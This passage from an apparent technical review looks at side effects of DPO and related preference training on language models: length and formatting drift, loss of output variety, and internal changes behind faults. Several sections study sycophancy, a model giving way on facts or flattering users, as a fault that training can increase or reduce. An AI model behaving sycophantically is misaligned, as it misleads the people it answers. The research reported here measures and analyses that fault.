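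DPO's sensitivity to contrast also makes it useful for subtle distinctions. ARCANE's same-character pairs limited the contrast mostly to the intended difference. But when different models write the two responses, every habit that separates those models becomes part of the contrast. If a large model wrote all the honest replies to poems and a small one wrote all the flattering replies, DPO would teach honesty along with the large model's other habits, possibly including a readiness to give way. The persona experiments by Maiya's team carried a similar risk, because a teacher model wrote only the chosen responses.

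Blank and colleagues suggest choosing teachers with similar rates of sycophancy, or drawing on a large pool of models. They trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and measured only one kind of sycophancy. Earlier work they cite found that agreement and flattery depend on separate directions in a model's internal activity. A model that gives in more often on factual questions may therefore be no more likely to flatter users about their poetry.

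### Length and formatting

Length is a more visible side effect. Raheja and Pochhi point out that if the chosen responses are usually longer than the rejected ones, the DPO gradient rewards length as well as quality. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) compared the DPO loss on 1,000 pairs and found it larger where the chosen response was longer. DPO gives these pairs more weight, so training favours long responses even more than the number of such pairs would suggest.

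Preference training can also make responses shorter. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), an SFT model's responses on Arena-Hard averaged 1,254 tokens before preference training, 921 after DPO and 796 after SimPO. Its win rate rose from 9.9% to 38.5% with DPO and 47.0% with SimPO. SimPO's responses were shorter than DPO's here but longer in the original experiments with Llama 3 Base, so neither method has a fixed effect on length.

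The format of the preference pairs can drastically change the length of a model's responses. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) used preference pairs to update a model's factual knowledge. Ordinary DPO moved the model towards the short template of the chosen responses, with outputs of about 15 words, while IPO and KTO shortened the outputs to the bare answer. A modified loss, designed to stop the model from learning style, made the responses too long instead. They averaged 200 words at the best point in training and 382 at the end. In some of the longest, the model gave its answer near the start, then repeated one sentence until it reached the limit. Some of the extra length was useful, though. On questions that only the modified method got right, the model usually recalled the relevant facts before answering.

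Developers can also use this sensitivity deliberately. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes an extra round of DPO for the Ling models, using pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting. This extra round reduced formatting errors. The developers also tried a length penalty, which controlled wordiness but risked penalising the long answers that difficult tasks require.

Preference training doesn't cause every recognisable habit of AI writing. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words when told to avoid them, and traces such habits to fine-tuning. But commercial developers combine SFT, preference training and other methods, so the finding doesn't identify which is responsible. *Not X, but When* (2026) examined an overused Mandarin construction in 12 open models at different stages of training, including two trained with DPO.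 Ten of the 12 used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, below the human rate of 0.94, while commercial models used it 2.4 to 8.7 times. DPO therefore doesn't produce this habit by itself.

Changing a model's tone can itself have side effects, whichever method is used. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prompted eight chat models to adopt styles such as "friendly" or "expert". Six of the eight became noticeably less professional in everyday conversation when told to be friendly. The researchers then tried SFT and DPO separately to restore the style that had suffered. Both often restored it but commonly weakened the style the prompt had requested. Judging from the responses, this may be because the same word choices often make a reply both friendlier and less professional.

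### Loss of variety

A model that has learned to respond tactfully to poets might still give them all the same reply. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) measured variety by having another language model read ten responses to the same prompt. If the earlier responses make the last one easy to predict, the set has little variety. The score also accounts for each response's plausibility, so random text does not count as varied. For OLMo 2 7B, the score fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after reinforcement learning.

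Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied how much of the loss each stage causes. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks from two Olmo 3 models, only one of which writes out its reasoning before answering, and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the change in variety at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

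| Model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With written reasoning | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Without written reasoning | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

SFT removed more variety than DPO in both models, even though DPO can turn a 60:40 preference into near-certainty. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the larger loss to the SFT data, in which two related teacher models wrote all the responses. The second model started from the first one's SFT version and had another round of SFT on responses from a wider range of sources. This recovered about 40% of the lost variety, so SFT can restore variety as well as remove it.

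DPO removed about a tenth of the variety that remained in the reasoning model, but over a third of what remained in the other model. Karouzos and colleagues think the reasoning model had already become so uniform that the chosen and rejected responses were both close to what it would usually write. The preference data also differed between the two models, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that uniformity from the effect of the data.

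The loss can be hard to notice because the wording may stay varied. On creative writing, the original model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, while the fully trained models produced about 2.6. Yet the reasoning model's score for variety of words and phrases rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Someone who asked such a model for 16 replies to the grandmother poem might get the same point about the glasses phrased in 16 different ways.

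Some loss of variety is welcome, because wrong answers also add variety. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, more than 80% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, about 60% on mathematics and less than 10% on one of the coding tests. Poems can't be checked for correctness in this way. Removing either the flattering replies or the rhyme reply would lower the variety score, but only losing the rhyme reply would be a fault. The trained models' stories were also judged better than the original model's more than 97% of the time.

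Training on more varied human examples doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026) collected 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers on pupils' essays, along with 1,477 mathematics problems from a published curriculum. They trained two chat models on about half of this material, apparently using SFT and DPO as alternatives. SFT trained the models to imitate the human responses, and DPO trained them to prefer those responses to model-written ones. The models' responses became more varied, but mostly on the surface, and the models did not learn to use a wider range of teaching approaches.

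Before training, the models made the teachers' most common type of comment even more often than the teachers did. Requests for a mechanical correction, such as fixing a spelling, made up 48% of the teachers' comments and 73% of the models'. In principle, SFT should bring the models' share down to 48%, and DPO should push it lower still, because the rejected responses contain more of these requests than the chosen ones. But a model can also make its writing more human by copying the teachers' phrasing, which appears in every example, while less common approaches, such as asking a pupil to reconcile two parts of an essay, appear in far fewer.

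### Changes inside the model

The tests so far measure what a model writes. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how SFT and DPO change the internal structure behind two faults in Llama 3.1 8B, endless repetition and sycophancy. For each fault, they used a simple classifier to pick out a few dozen internal units whose activity distinguished responses with the fault from responses without it. They then found the main directions in which the activity of these units varied. Together, these directions form a low-dimensional space that the researchers used to represent the behaviour.

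Training could change the behaviour by moving this space, which the paper calls rewriting. It could also leave the space in place but change how often the model enters it or how strongly the space affects the output, which the paper calls reweighting. To tell the two apart, the paper compares the space before and after training. An overlap of 1 means the space has not moved, and an overlap of 0 means the new space is at right angles to the old one.

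The model was trained both to increase and to reduce each fault. DPO replaced SFT in one set of runs and followed it in another. Each table cell gives the result of training to increase the fault, then the result of training to reduce it.

| Fault and training | Overlap with the original | Average angle | Fault score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, SFT | 0.69, 0.71 | 28°, 26° | 0.72, 0.37 |
| Repetition, DPO | 0.96, 0.92 | 4°, 7° | 0.40, 0.43 |
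| Repetition, SFT then DPO | 0.60, 0.60 | 36°, 35° | 0.94, 0.56 |
| Sycophancy, SFT | 0.77, 0.80 | 25°, 22° | 0.65, 0.33 |
| Sycophancy, DPO | 0.94, 0.94 | 10°, 10° | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Sycophancy, SFT then DPO | 0.72, 0.70 | 29°, 31° | 0.67, 0.30 |

On average, the overlap was 0.745 after SFT and 0.939 after DPO, with angles of 25.1° and 7.6°. Running DPO after SFT did not move the space back towards its original position. Wang, Yang and colleagues conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the structure behind a behaviour, while reward-based training, which in these experiments means DPO, mostly reweights it. If so, the structure behind a fault would still be in the model after DPO had suppressed the fault.

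The last column of the table weakens that conclusion, because DPO on its own hardly changed either behaviour. The models trained to increase and to reduce sycophancy ended only 0.04 apart, compared with 0.32 after SFT. The model trained to repeat itself less repeated itself slightly more than the one trained to repeat itself more. The internal structure may have stayed in place because DPO had so little effect.

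The settings make this likely, because SFT used a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO's and ran for 100 to 600 steps, while DPO ran for 60. The training experiments also used only one model and one random seed. "Rewriting" overstates even the SFT result, since after SFT the original space still separated responses with and without the fault 81% to 97% as well as the new one did. The evidence for reweighting is weaker still, because measures of how often the model entered the space and how strongly the space affected the output varied with the behaviour and the method of measurement. A fairer comparison would train with SFT and DPO until each had changed the behaviour by the same amount, then measure how far the space had moved.
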